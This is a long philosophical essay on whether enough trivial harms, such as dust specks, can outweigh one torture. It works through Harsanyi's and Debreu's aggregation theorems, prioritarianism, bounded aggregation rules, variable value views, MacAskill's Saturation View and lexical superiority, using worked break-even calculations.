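Some critics accept adding utilities but distrust Harsanyi's argument for it. *Harsanyi's trick*, a 2022 blog post, applies his reasoning to holidays whose value depends on their remoteness (how far away they are) and duration. Suppose we define the value of a lottery over holidays as the average of their values, and define its remoteness and duration as averages too. Both steps look like conventions. Together they imply that an even chance of two holidays is as good as one holiday halfway between them, so value must change in a straight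 line with remoteness and duration. The post concludes that Harsanyi's assumptions are plausible individually but very demanding together. A commenter replied that one could call any proof a trick on these grounds. That is fair, but the example does show how much Harsanyi's result depends on the conditions about risk.

The post's preferred theorem, which the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1960, does not involve risk. Marcus Fleming had proved a similar result in 1952. Debreu's theorem assumes separability instead of expected utility theory. It needs at least three people, because when there are only two and a choice affects both, there is no unaffected person for separability to apply to.

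Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof as a way of building a measuring rod. We choose a small gain for Ana and find the gain for Ben, starting from the bottom of his scale, that matters exactly as much. We then find the next gain for him that matters as much as Ana's, and continue up his scale, counting each gain as one step. We do the same for a third person, Cat, and use Ben's first gain to mark the rest of Ana's scale. By separability, whether Ana's gain matters as much as Ben's cannot depend on how Cat is doing, so the steps still matter equally when other people's welfare changes. We can therefore take a step away from one person and give a step to another without making the outcome better or worse. Every outcome is then as good as one in which a single person has all the steps, and by Pareto the outcome with more steps is better.

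The number of steps up to a person's level of well-being w is g(w), and social value is g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ). Pareto makes g increase with well-being, and anonymity makes g the same for everyone. The steps are equal in moral importance but can represent different gains in well-being. If each step takes a larger gain than the one before, g is concave. Making g a straight line requires a further condition. The economist Eric Maskin proposed one such condition, that multiplying everyone's well-being by the same positive number and adding the same amount to each must never change a ranking.

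Continuity means something different here than in the table of axioms, since there are no risks. It requires that if one outcome is better than another, small enough changes in well-being don't reverse the ranking. The rule that puts the worst-off person first violates this. Suppose Ana is at 50 and Ben at 100 in one outcome, while Ana is slightly above 50 and Ben at 60 in another. The rule ranks the second outcome higher, however small Ana's gain, but if Ana is at exactly 50 in both, it ranks the first higher. Because it violates continuity, the rule can avoid the torture verdict while satisfying the other conditions.

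W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that separability for overlapping groups extends to the groups we get by combining them, so we only need to assume separability for pairs of people. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson later developed theorems of this kind for populations of different sizes.

### What can curve and what cannot

Both routes allow a curve inside each person's term, but neither allows one over the number of people. In Harsanyi's framework this takes only a few lines to show. Suppose that a hundred people face one of two risks. Either there is a 1% chance that all of them get a speck, or one of them, chosen at random, certainly gets one. Each person's chance of a speck is 1% both ways, so by ex ante Pareto the two risks are equally bad. If B(k) is the badness of specks for k people, then

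B(100) / 100 = B(1)

and a hundred specks are exactly a hundred times as bad as one. The same holds for any other number, whatever the shape of u.

Separability gives the same result without appealing to risk. Suppose that the first speck counts as 1, the millionth counts as only 0.01, and an itch counts as 0.5. We must give either a speck to Dan or an itch to Eve. If nobody else has a speck, it is better to give Eve the itch. If a million other people have specks whatever we choose, Dan's speck counts as only about 0.01, so it is better to give him the speck. The answer then depends on people whom the choice does not affect, which separability forbids.

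The break-even number is therefore a ratio of two differences in one person's utility:

break-even number = [u(unharmed) − u(torture)] / [u(unharmed) − u(speck)]

The numerator is finite because, under continuity, no harm can be infinitely worse than another, as *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* notes about Harsanyi's framework. If a speck is bad at all, the denominator is above zero, so the ratio is finite.

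If a chance p of torture is exactly as bad for a person as a speck for certain, then p times the ratio's numerator equals its denominator, so the break-even number is 1/p. If a speck is as bad for someone as a 1-in-10-billion chance of torture, that number is 10 billion. This calculation doesn't depend on how vNM utility relates to well-being, so the dispute between Harsanyi and Sen doesn't affect it. It does require equal weights, because if each person counted for half as much as the one before, no number of specks would add up to more than two of the first person's. Anonymity excludes such weights.

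Without risk, the argument needs one more axiom, because Debreu's theorem applies to one population size at a time and g could change as the population grows. Suppose that in a population of N people the loss from torture always counts as N² times the loss from a speck. Specks for all N people would then never be as bad as one torture, even though the ranking for each population size would satisfy separability, continuity, Pareto and anonymity. Replication invariance rules this out by requiring the same g for every population size. The break-even number is then finite again, although a curve in g can make it much larger or smaller.

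## Can diminishing utility or priority for the worse off answer the objection?

The axioms allow each person's term in the sum to be non-linear, and many people who reply that utility is not linear have this kind of curve in mind. The most familiar example relates money to well-being. Suppose that each doubling of a person's income adds 10 to their well-being, and that Ana's income is $90,000 and Ben's is $10,000. If Ana gives Ben $10,000, his income doubles and he gains 10, while she loses only 1.7. Further transfers keep raising their total well-being until their incomes are equal.

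Diminishing marginal utility therefore answers the complaint that utilitarians don't care how resources are distributed. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit calls it an important utilitarian reason to aim for equality of resources, though not of well-being.

Diminishing utility also corrects the totals in some cases that resemble the dust specks. Imagine that everyone has $100,000, and that we must take either one cent from each of ten million people or $99,000 from one person. Taking the cents removes more money, $100,000 in all, but lowers total well-being by only about 14 units. Taking the $99,000 leaves one person with $1,000 and lowers well-being by 66 units, so a utilitarian would take the cents.

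Diminishing utility doesn't help with specks and torture, because the case already describes the harms in units of well-being. The losses of 0.0001 and 200 are outputs of the utility curve, so applying the curve to them would count its effect twice. Even in the money case, the curve only raises the break-even number from 9.9 million people to about 46 million.

Choices between gambles, such as Ana's coin toss for $1 million, can reflect a dislike of risk as well as the value of each extra dollar. *What's in a u?* (Alaoui and Penta, 2025) formally separates the two. The figures for specks and torture already account for the value of money. The dislike of risk is a curve over well-being, and if it belongs in the sum at all, it works in the same way as a prioritarian's curve, so gambling isn't evidence for a further curve.

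### Is pain logarithmic?

Forum discussions of the dust specks often use a non-linear scale for pain. A LessWrong post, *A response to "Torture vs. Dustspeck"*, contrasts a "linear" view of suffering, which favors the torture, with a "logarithmic" one, on which different forms of suffering are not equal and cannot be added as simple units. Its author leans toward the logarithmic view.

"Logarithmic" is ambiguous. It could mean that total badness grows with the logarithm of the number of victims, which is not a claim about pain. As a claim about pain, it presumably means that ordinary ratings compress the top of the scale, as decibels do for sound. Suppose that each step on a scale from 0 to 10 makes pain ten times as bad, that a speck rates 0 and lasts a second, and that torture rates 10. A second of torture is then 10 billion times as bad as a speck. Fifty years contain about 1.6 billion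 seconds, so about 16 quintillion (1.6 × 10^19) specks would be as bad as fifty years of torture.

Torture may also be worse than its duration suggests. The post's author argues that fifty years is far longer than it takes to destroy a person's mind, and calls the suffering "effectively infinite". But even if each month of torture were twice as bad as the month before, the break-even number after six hundred months would have about two hundred digits, while a tower of just four 3s has more than three trillion.

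If pain does work like this, the figure for torture should be much larger than 200, and the calculation can go ahead as before. Even "effectively infinite" suffering is finite, and a commenter told the author that the reasoning for torture works if torture's badness is finite. The commenter added that there are "other problems" if it is infinite.

### The utility monster

Diminishing marginal utility also does not answer one of the best-known objections to utilitarianism. Conversable Economist's *Robert Nozick Utility Monsters and Experience Machines* (2019) quotes Nozick's passage on "utility monsters", who gain enormously more from any sacrifice by others than those others lose. The sum rule then seems to require sacrificing everyone else "in the monster's maw".

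Suppose that a monster gains one unit of well-being from every $100, however much it already has, while everyone else gains 10 units from each doubling of income. Taking $100 from someone with $100,000 and giving it to the monster lowers that person's well-being by 0.014 units and raises the monster's by 1. Such transfers keep raising the total until everyone else is down to about $1,440, where a dollar does them as much good as it does the monster.

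Diminishing marginal utility does not answer Nozick's utility monster objection because his example stipulates that the monster has no diminishing returns, as Ghatanathoah (2012) explains in *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?* Money usually does less for people who are richer, but Parfit points out that this is not a universal law, and that utilitarians would favor giving more to the better off wherever it failed.

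In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell (2021) suggests that our intuitions about Nozick's monster may reverse if it instead starts out in massive suffering. In a 2018 post on his blog, Philosophy, et cetera, he argued that everyone should accept the utilitarian verdict about this suffering monster, at least when nobody owns the resources yet. If so, the trouble with Nozick's monster is that it is already so well off, not that one being outweighs many.

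Critics who prefer the specks should agree, since they also want one person's enormous gain (escaping torture) to outweigh small losses to many others. So they can't object to Nozick's monster on the ground that one must never outweigh many. The remaining objection is that benefits to the well off matter less. Chappell suspects that this is a sensible rule of thumb about resources that people have mistakenly extended to well-being, but prioritarians accept it as true of well-being too.

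### Priority for the worse off

Parfit named this idea the Priority View and drew an analogy with altitude. People higher up a mountain find it harder to breathe, and would find it just as hard if no one were lower down. Similarly, a benefit to a badly off person matters more because of that person's own level, whether or not anyone else is better off. Resources have diminishing marginal utility, and on this view utility has diminishing marginal moral importance. Unlike the generalization that money has diminishing utility, this is a moral claim, so no unusual creature can be an exception to it.

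Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug, who both defend the view, set out its standard form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025). It is the sum described earlier, in which a concave function g weights each person's well-being. One such function is

g(w) = −exp(−w/20)

where exp(x) means e to the power of x, and e is about 2.718. Its values are negative and climb toward zero as well-being increases. At a well-being of 100 the value is −0.0067, and at −100 it is −148.4.

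| | Loss of well-being | Loss after applying g |
|---|---|---|
| One speck, for a person at 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0000000337 |
| One torture, from 100 to −100 | 200 | 148.4 |
| Specks that are as bad as one torture | 2 million | 4.4 billion |

The break-even number rises about 2,200-fold. A unit of well-being counts roughly 22,000 times as much at −100 as at 100, but the torture victim loses units at every level in between, so the average unit lost counts about 2,200 times as much as a unit at 100.

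Prioritarianism doesn't settle how steep g should be. Parfit introduced the view with an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a family chooses between living in a city and a suburb. In the city, one child would have a well-being of 20 and a sick sibling 10. In the suburb, they would have 25 and 9. The sum rule favors the suburb, and so does the function above. Changing the constant in that function from 20 to 5 gives the sick child enough priority to favor the city. The same change raises the break-even number for the specks to about 1.2 × 10^22, which is still negligible compared with 3^^^3.

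John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism really differs from utilitarianism, since we could call g(w) "well-being" and add that up. Adler and Holtug reply that we should measure well-being independently of the moral ranking we want to reach. This dispute doesn't affect the specks case, because relabeling the numbers leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

### Why the number stays finite

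No other choice of g does better, as long as it meets two conditions. Suppose that everyone is at 100, that g has a finite value at the torture victim's level, and that its slope m at 100 is above zero. Since g is concave, it is at least as steep just below 100 as it is at 100. Each speck therefore costs at least 0.0001 × m, which keeps the ratio of the two losses finite:

break-even number ≤ [g(100) − g(−100)] / (0.0001 × m)

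Parfit accepted that, on the priority view, sufficient benefits to the better off can outweigh benefits to the worse off. In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne object that even trivial benefits to the better off can do this if there are enough of them.

Suppose g levels off at 99, so that its slope above that point is zero. Specks for people at 100 then count for nothing, however many there are, but so does a loss ten thousand times as large. A concave curve that has gone flat can't rise again, so no benefit to anyone above 99 would make an outcome better either, which violates Pareto. Enough specks can also still outweigh the torture if they fall on people at 90, where the curve still slopes. The same is true if the slope only approaches zero. With the exponential function and everyone at 200, the break-even number is about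 650 billion.

The other possibility is that g falls to minus infinity at the torture victim's level. The logarithm belongs to a family of curves that many prioritarians use, the Atkinson functions, and Nojoumian (2024), in *Partial Aggregation for Prioritarians*, notes that they behave extremely near zero. If we shift the scale so that −100 becomes the zero point, then g(w) = ln(w + 100), and no number of specks is as bad as the torture. But if the victim is left at −99.9999, better off by the equivalent of one speck, the break-even number is only 29 million. Infinite badness also creates other problems, such as giving two tortures the same score as one.

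Nojoumian recommends a limit at the other end of the curve. The exponential function never rises above zero, which limits how much any benefit to one person can count. This restrains the utility monster. If a monster starts at 100, its gains can add at most 0.0067 to social value, which justifies taking no more than about 14 units from one other person at 100. The limit does not help with the specks, because it applies to each person separately and the number of people has no limit.

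### Stronger kinds of priority

Someone could instead give the worst-off person absolute priority, which avoids the torture verdict. Adler and Holtug explain why few prioritarians go that far. Imagine that Darsh and everyone in a large group have the same serious chronic illness, and Darsh also gets tension headaches. A pill can either stop his headaches from becoming slightly worse or cure everyone in the group of the illness. Absolute priority requires us to help Darsh, even if the group has thousands of members.

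A subtler option is to weight people by their rank instead of their level of well-being. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a rule that gives the best-off person's well-being a weight of 1 and doubles the weight with each step down the ranking, so the worst-off person's weight is larger than all the others combined. Under this rule, one torture is about a million times as bad as specks for everybody, however many people there are. Large benefits to others can still outweigh a small enough loss to the worst-off person, so the rule would favor curing Darsh's group.

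The rule violates replication invariance. For two people, it ranks well-being levels of 3 and 10 above 5 and 5, by 16 to 15. If we copy both populations once, the ranking reverses, and four people at 5 rank above two at 3 and two at 10, by 75 to 66. The rule also violates separability, since how much a person's loss matters depends on how many others are better off. A prioritarian who keeps both axioms has to put the priority into g.

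### The conflict with ex ante Pareto

Even the standard version can violate ex ante Pareto when risk is involved. In the world of ten million people, the earlier lottery for one torture lowers each person's expected well-being by 0.00002, a fifth of the loss from a speck. If a prospect is worth its expected well-being, as Bernoulli's hypothesis holds, the lottery is better than the specks for everyone, so ex ante Pareto favors it. But with the exponential g, the specks reduce total priority-weighted well-being by only 0.34, while the torture reduces it by 148.4 whoever loses the draw. The prioritarian therefore chooses the specks, even though they give every person a worse prospect.

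Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, accepts this kind of result and rejects ex ante Pareto. In his example, one of two strangers, Tom and Ted, is at 10 and the other is at 80, with equal chances of either being the worse off. We can raise the worse-off man to 20 or the better-off man to 91. Raising the better-off man gives both Tom and Ted an expected well-being of 50.5, compared with 50 if we help the worse-off man. Parfit would still help the worse-off man. If we knew that Tom was worse off, prioritarians would agree that we should help him, and Parfit thinks it is irrelevant that we don't know which man it is, because one of them is certainly at 10.

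The same reply works for the lottery, because we know it will leave somebody being tortured. It is less convincing when only one person is involved. Suppose Ted doesn't exist, and Tom is equally likely to be at 10 or at 80. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve object that prioritarians would still choose the option with the lower expected well-being for Tom, although nobody else has a competing claim. Parfit answers that nothing has changed from Tom's point of view, so a complaint that is justified when Ted exists is also justified when he doesn't. This is consistent, but it overrides Tom's interests, as far as anyone can judge them in advance, without benefiting anyone else. Some prioritarians avoid this by applying g only when people's interests conflict.

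Another version applies g to each person's expected well-being instead of their actual well-being. It satisfies ex ante Pareto and favors the lottery. But prioritarians rank every possible result of the lottery below the specks, so this version prefers an option that is certain to turn out worse. This violates a principle that Adler and Holtug call State Dominance. They point out that anyone who thinks it an improvement to move well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one without changing the total must choose between State Dominance and ex ante Pareto.

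Prioritarians who reject Bernoulli's hypothesis can say instead that a prospect's value for a person is the expected value of g. A speck would then be as bad for someone at 100 as a 1-in-4.4-billion chance of torture. The 1-in-10-million lottery would therefore be worse for everyone than the specks, and the conflict would disappear.

Prioritarians who keep the hypothesis and reject ex ante Pareto avoid the earlier argument about Ana and the lottery, because its second step relies on that axiom. But their view only raises the break-even number. In a world of ten billion people, specks for everyone produce a total loss of 337 after applying g, which still exceeds the loss of 148.4 from the torture.

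## Can each further trivial harm count for less than the one before?

Prioritarians weight a speck by how well off its victim is, so among equally well-off people they count the ten-billionth speck as much as the first. A different reply makes total badness a non-linear function of the number of victims. Let D(n) be the total badness of n people each getting a speck, in units of the first speck. Under the sum rule, D(n) = n. If D flattens as n grows, each further speck adds less than the one before.

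### Curves that never stop rising

With the earlier figures, one torture is 2 million times as bad as the first speck, so the break-even number is the n for which D(n) equals 2 million.

| Curve | What the millionth speck adds | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|
| D(n) = n | 1 | 2 million |
| D(n) = √n | 0.0005 | 4 trillion |
| D(n) = log₂(1 + n) | 0.0000014 | a number with about 602,000 digits |

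The logarithm discounts later specks so severely that going from one billion to two billion makes the outcome worse by only as much as the first speck did. But taking the base-3 logarithm of 3^^^3 removes just one layer of its tower of 3s. Any curve that rises without limit eventually passes 2 million, so it gives a finite break-even number.

### A ceiling below the torture

A bounded curve does block the verdict, as long as its limit is lower than the badness of the torture. One example is

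badness of specks for n people = 100 × n / (n + k)

where k is the number of victims at which the badness reaches half its ceiling. If k is 1 billion, specks for a billion people have a badness of 50, specks for nine billion have a badness of 90, and specks for 3^^^3 people stay just under 100. The torture has a badness of 200, so there is no break-even number.

This rule satisfies several of the axioms. Every speck makes the outcome slightly worse, as Pareto requires, and who gets the speck doesn't matter, as anonymity requires. The ranking is also transitive, because it orders outcomes by number.

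The ceiling is harder to reconcile with the harm each speck does. With these figures, the first speck counts as 0.0000001, a thousandth of the 0.0001 of harm it does to its victim. To count it in full, we would have to lower k to 1 million. Whatever curve we choose, we cannot count the first 2 million specks in full and keep the total below 200. The discount therefore has to start by the time there are as many victims as people in a large city, far fewer than the astronomical numbers at which people might distrust their intuitions anyway.

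The ceiling must also apply to the harm from specks, not to total well-being. If we add up everyone's well-being and then apply a bounded function to the total, a larger total still gets a larger value, so the ranking of risk-free outcomes stays the same and the torture still comes out better.

The rule also needs a single ceiling for all trivial harms together, rather than a separate one for each kind. If specks, itches and hiccups each have a ceiling of 100, then nine billion of each have a combined badness of 270, which is more than the torture. A single ceiling requires a line between trivial harms and serious ones.

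### A coin flip for two billion people

The bounded rule conflicts with ex ante Pareto. In a world of two billion people, we could toss a fair coin and give everyone a speck on heads and no one a speck on tails, or we could pick exactly one billion people at random and give each a speck. We set k at 1 billion and measure badness as a fraction of the ceiling.

| | Possible results | Expected badness |
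|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 2 billion specks (2/3) or none (0) | ½ × 2/3 = 1/3 |
| Exactly half | 1 billion specks (1/2) | 1/2 |

Each person has an even chance of a speck under either option, so by ex ante Pareto the two are equally good, but the bounded rule ranks the coin flip as clearly better. It still ranks the flip as better if we bias the coin to land heads 74% of the time, because 0.74 × 2/3 is about 0.49. That bias raises everyone's chance of a speck from 50% to 74%, so the rule favors an option that is worse for everyone.

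A defender could say in favor of the coin flip that it might leave nobody with a speck. This defense is less attractive when the harm is serious. If a curve of the same shape applied to deaths, it would favor an even chance that all two billion people die over the certain death of one billion.

The philosopher Petra Kosonen's thesis, *Tiny probabilities of vast value*, studies the same conflict in a more general form. It shows that bounded decision theories, when combined with an additive ranking of outcomes, prescribe prospects that are "better for no one and worse for some". In the abstract of a talk, Kosonen attributes this to the non-linear step from total well-being to the utilities that guide decisions. A forum post, *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining*, concludes that taking this step undermines the main arguments for utilitarianism. This is true of Harsanyi's argument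 at least, since ex ante Pareto is one of its premises.

Averaging can have the same effect. *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected* (2023) discusses the view that ranks gambles by their expected average well-being. Suppose a coin toss determines whether Ana is alone in the world or shares it with nine others. A policy lowers her well-being by 5 if she is alone, raises it by 10 if she isn't, and affects nobody else. Ana gains 2.5 in expectation, but the expected average falls by 2, because her gain is averaged over ten people.

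One could avoid the coin-flip result by applying the curve to the expected number of victims. Both options then have an expected one billion victims, so they tie. But under this rule, a 1% chance of specks for ten trillion people has an expected 100 billion victims and a badness of 99, while a 1% chance of one torture has a badness of 2. The rule therefore favors risking the torture, even though it ranks the torture as worse than the specks if either one happens. This violates State Dominance, as does the version of prioritarianism that weights expected well-being.

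### Specks on distant planets

The bounded rule also violates separability, as any non-linear function of the number of victims must. With k at 1 billion, if a billion people on a distant planet have specks, another speck here counts a quarter as much as it would if no one else had one. It counts a hundredth as much if nine billion people there have specks, and a millionth as much if 999 billion do.

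If each further speck counts for less than the one before, and Ana has a headache as bad as 500 specks counted at the full weight of the first, then we would need to know how many specks are suffered on other planets to decide whether to give her an aspirin or spare a thousand people a speck each.

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) cites an estimate that about 100 billion humans have ever lived. Nearly all of them must have had something in their eye at some point. If the rule also counts these past specks, they have already used up 99% of the ceiling, and all future specks together can add only about 1 unit of badness.

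The rule also breaks replication invariance. A harm to Ana with a badness of 45 is less bad than specks for a billion people, which have a badness of 50. If we copy everyone once, the two larger harms have a total badness of 90, while specks for two billion people have a badness of about 67, so the ranking reverses.

Tarsney and Thomas object to one natural fix, ignoring everyone our choices can no longer affect, because people with the same values would then work against each other. In their example, two average utilitarians choose one after the other, and each counts only people alive at the time of their own choice or later. The first can create a person with welfare 0, who will be dead by the second choice, or a person with welfare −1, who will still be alive. The second can create three people with welfare 5 or one person with welfare 6.

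If the first creates the person at 0, the second will create one person at 6, for an overall average of 3. If the first creates the person at −1, the second will create three people at 5, because they raise the average more, and the overall average will be 3.5. So the first chooses the life at −1, although both think a life at 0 followed by three people at 5 would have been better.

### Variable value views

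Philosophers who study populations of different sizes have developed the idea of diminishing value much further. Thomas Hurka introduced "variable value" views in 1983, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng discussed one in 1989. In the simplest version,

value = average well-being × g(number of people)

where g is concave and bounded. Adding people at the average level improves a small population by nearly as much as the sum rule says, but it hardly improves a large one.

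This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. If g(n) = n / (n + 10 billion), ten billion people at a well-being of 100 have a value of 50. A population at a well-being of 0.01 can never have a value above 0.01, however large it is.

These views don't answer the specks objection, for the same reason that averaging doesn't. Both outcomes contain the same people, so g has the same value in each. Their curve depends on how many people exist, but answering the objection requires one that depends on how many people suffer a harm.

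These views also show how hard it is to bend a curve by the right amount. *Calibrating variable-value population ethics* (Spears and Stefánsson 2021) adapts a result about money by the economist Matthew Rabin, who showed that a slight bend over small sums implies an extreme one over large sums. For example, if someone who maximizes expected utility always turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any amount at all.

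Spears and Stefánsson assume that humanity has a long and prosperous future. They require that adding one person with an excellent life, such as a typical professor in a rich country today, not make the world worse. Variable value views that meet this modest requirement imply countless instances of the Repugnant Conclusion, in which a particular population of barely worthwhile lives ranks above a particular population of very good ones.

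The curve for specks has a similar problem. If k is 1 million, the first speck counts in full, but once ten billion people have specks, another one counts about a hundred-millionth as much.

### The Saturation View

*The Saturation View*, a Forethought draft from April 2026, sets out a theory that applies diminishing value to experiences that resemble each other. The philosopher William MacAskill developed the theory with Tarsney. It starts by comparing a world where people live a great variety of very good lives with a world of the same size where everyone is an exact copy of the first world's best-off person.

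MacAskill finds the varied world better than the world of copies, but Pareto and anonymity together imply the opposite. By Pareto, raising everyone in the varied world to the level of its best-off member makes it better. It then has the same well-being levels as the world of copies, so by anonymity the two are equally good. The Saturation View therefore restricts both axioms to comparisons in which the types of experience stay the same.

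The Forethought draft compares the possible types of experience to points on a color wheel with a light above each one. Every experience sends current to the lights at and near its own type. Brightness rises with the current but levels off, so each additional near-copy of an experience adds less. Good and bad experiences have separate sets of lights, and the value of a world is its total positive brightness minus its total negative brightness.

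A toy version has nine types of experience, arranged in a three-by-three grid. The central cell contains every experience with a well-being between −0.01 and 0.01, and these add only to the brightness of that cell. The other eight cells contain stronger experiences, whose well-being spreads equally over their own cell and its neighbors, including diagonal ones. A cell that receives an amount x has brightness x / (x + 1), which has the same shape as the bounded curve for specks.

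Specks belong in the central cell, so their total badness can't exceed 1. A torture of −200 in a corner cell sends 50 to each of four cells. Each of those cells then has a brightness of 50/51, so the total badness is 3.92. One torture is therefore worse than any number of specks, if nothing else bad has happened.

A second torture of the same type adds only 0.04. A fourth adds 0.0066, the same as about 302 million specks, so more specks than that are worse than the fourth torture. In this toy world, whether specks can outweigh a torture depends on how many other people have already gone through something similar.

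#### Cheap suffering

MacAskill chose the toy numbers for easy arithmetic, and they make the curve level off much too soon, but any curve with a limit levels off eventually. If 20 million tortures of this type have taken place in the toy world, any number of further ones would together make things worse by at most 0.000000004. If nothing good has happened there yet, one faintly pleasant experience at 0.001 makes things better by about 0.001. Adding that experience along with another billion tortures would then be better than doing nothing.

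MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and regards the treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against the view. The draft considers three ways of treating negative value:

- Bad experiences add up in a straight line, and only good ones have diminishing value.
- Both have diminishing value, with limits equally far from zero.
- Both have diminishing value, but badness has a more distant limit than goodness.

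Adding up bad experiences linearly avoids making further suffering count for less, but it also restores the original verdict that enough specks are worse than torture, with a break-even number of 2 million. MacAskill has other reasons to resist linear addition. One is that it implies that, for any amount of terrible suffering, a world containing only a far larger number of blissful lives and enough very slightly bad lives would be worse.

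MacAskill also argues that any view with a limit on badness has a similar problem if it ranks gambles by expected value. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or to contain an enormous amount of suffering. We can either do nothing or adopt a plan that adds one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. If the existing suffering has brought the world close enough to the limit, the plan has a higher expected value than doing nothing.

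The draft softens the problem by making the limit astronomically distant and the curve almost straight until it gets there. Further suffering would then count for almost nothing only after an astronomical number of near-identical experiences. But this also removes the view's answer to the specks, because if the curve is almost straight for the first trillion specks, 3 million of them are already worse than the torture. A much lower limit just for specks would have to take effect within the first 2 million, or else each speck would have to count as far less bad than it is for its victim.

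#### Critics and replies

In a comment on MacAskill's forum post *The Saturation View* (2026), Tobias Häberli argues that the draft understates how bad it is to give up separability. Torture is just as bad for the victim if someone else has already suffered similar torture. Without separability, the value of what we do would also depend on facts we can probably never learn, such as whether distant aliens have experiences like ours.

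The draft's answer is that only similar experiences affect each other's value, so the lives of aliens or ancient Egyptians will usually make no difference. MacAskill thinks that if trillions of exact replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed, it would be natural to consider that before creating another. Häberli replies that the view is partly motivated by the sum rule's implications for enormous populations, so it is fair to judge the view by its own implications for them. The specks are an especially hard case for MacAskill's answer because they are all nearly identical.

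Another commenter, JKM, applies the argument for variety to pain. JKM would choose a torture slightly milder than the worst possible one over alternating between the two, because less suffering matters more than variety. In a follow-up post, MacAskill reports mixed intuitions about whether varied tortures are worse than repeated ones, and suggests that the theory could treat all bad experiences as a single type. This would answer JKM's objection, but the badness of a world would then depend only on its total suffering and always rise with it, so enough specks would again be worse than the torture.

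Elliott Thornley objects that moving from the world of copies to the varied world makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replies that variety is a fact about the whole pattern of a world, and that most people would want variety within their own lives too. Few people would choose to repeat their best moment forever, even if they could never get bored.

The analogy is much weaker for pain. Someone who has had 999 headaches and forgotten all of them has as much reason to take a painkiller for the next one as for the first.

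To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the view must assume that barely good experiences can light only a small part of the wheel. Paolo Lammens calls this assumption an ad hoc patch, since barely good lives might be just as diverse as excellent ones. The draft offers some independent support for it, namely that the range of barely good levels is narrow and that some experiences, such as creative insight, may not come in a barely good form. It also says that the structure can rest on our moral judgments about which variety is worth having.

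Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticizes the view for being calibrated to its authors' intuitions in this way. The criticism matters for the specks because the toy model ranks the torture as worse only by limiting trivial experiences to lighting one cell out of nine. If specks could light four cells, as a torture in a corner cell does, enough specks would be worse than a single torture. Confining specks to one cell to make torture come out worse doesn't explain why torture is worse.

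### When the background is large

Giving up separability also makes it uncertain how much these theories differ from a sum in practice. Tarsney and Thomas prove that many non-additive theories come to agree with additive ones when the "background population", the people whom the choice doesn't affect, is large enough.

Average utilitarianism is an example. If N people have an average well-being of c, adding one person at w changes the average by (w − c) / (N + 1). When N is very large, the divisor is almost the same for every option, so the best option is the one with the highest sum of w − c for the people added. This is critical-level utilitarianism, a version of the sum rule on which a new life improves the world only if its well-being is above c. Variable value views converge on the same theory. Many egalitarian theories converge on prioritarianism, whose function g then depends on how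 well-being is distributed in the background population.

People can exploit this kind of agreement. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, everyone in the Milky Way is an average utilitarian and everyone in Andromeda is a total utilitarian. The Andromedans create a vast number of small animals with well-being close to zero and send us proof that they have done so. Because the background average would then be near zero, we would start making choices that maximize total well-being.

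The results hold only if the background keeps the same character as it grows, such as the same average or distribution of well-being, and is large relative to the options being compared. Tarsney and Thomas estimate very cautiously that 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, assuming 100 billion alive at any time and a tenth of them dying each year. That background is large relative to most human choices but negligible relative to 3^^^3 specks.

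There is also a mathematical condition on the difference that added people make to the value of the world. When this difference is multiplied by a factor that depends only on the size of the background, the result must approach a sum of separate contributions from each added person as the background grows.

Whether a bounded rule for specks usefully meets this condition depends on how it treats torture. Suppose that only specks have diminishing badness. As the number of specks in the background grows, another speck comes to add almost nothing, while another torture still adds 200. The rule therefore converges on a sum in which specks count for nothing. That limit violates Pareto, and Tarsney and Thomas consider only limits that satisfy it.

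The alternative is to let tortures have diminishing badness as well. We can use the same k of 1 billion and set the ceiling so that the first torture still counts as 200, which is as much as 2 billion first specks. If the background contains s specks and t tortures and grows with their ratio fixed, the badness of another speck and that of another torture both shrink with the square of the background's size. Multiplying by that square leaves each with a fixed weight above zero, so the rule converges on an ordinary sum with

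break-even number = 2 billion × (s / t)²

If the background contains a thousand specks for every torture, the break-even number is 2 quadrillion. Counting every torture in full avoids this result, but defenders of the theory then have to explain why each further speck counts for less than the one before and each further torture doesn't.

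## Could torture be worse than any number of trivial harms?

A view based on lexical superiority can count every speck in full, but on a separate scale that only breaks ties between outcomes with equal amounts of serious harm. The name comes from the way a lexicon, or dictionary, orders words by their first letter and uses the second only when the first letters match.

### Badness as a pair of numbers

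Suppose we record badness as a pair of numbers, one for serious harm and one for trivial harm. Fifty years of torture is (200, 0) and a speck is (0, 0.0001). We combine harms by adding each number separately, so two tortures are (400, 0) and ten million specks are (0, 1,000). The outcome with the higher first number is worse, and the second number matters only if the first numbers are equal. One torture is then worse than 3^^^3 specks, because 200 is more than 0.

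Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, uses pairs like these to show how someone who ranks outcomes by total well-being could avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, trace the underlying idea to Francis Hutcheson in the eighteenth century and to Mill, who thought some pleasures are worth more than any quantity of others. Nebel also cites Edmund Gurney, who suggested in 1887 that some duration of torture would be worse than any duration of moderate pain.

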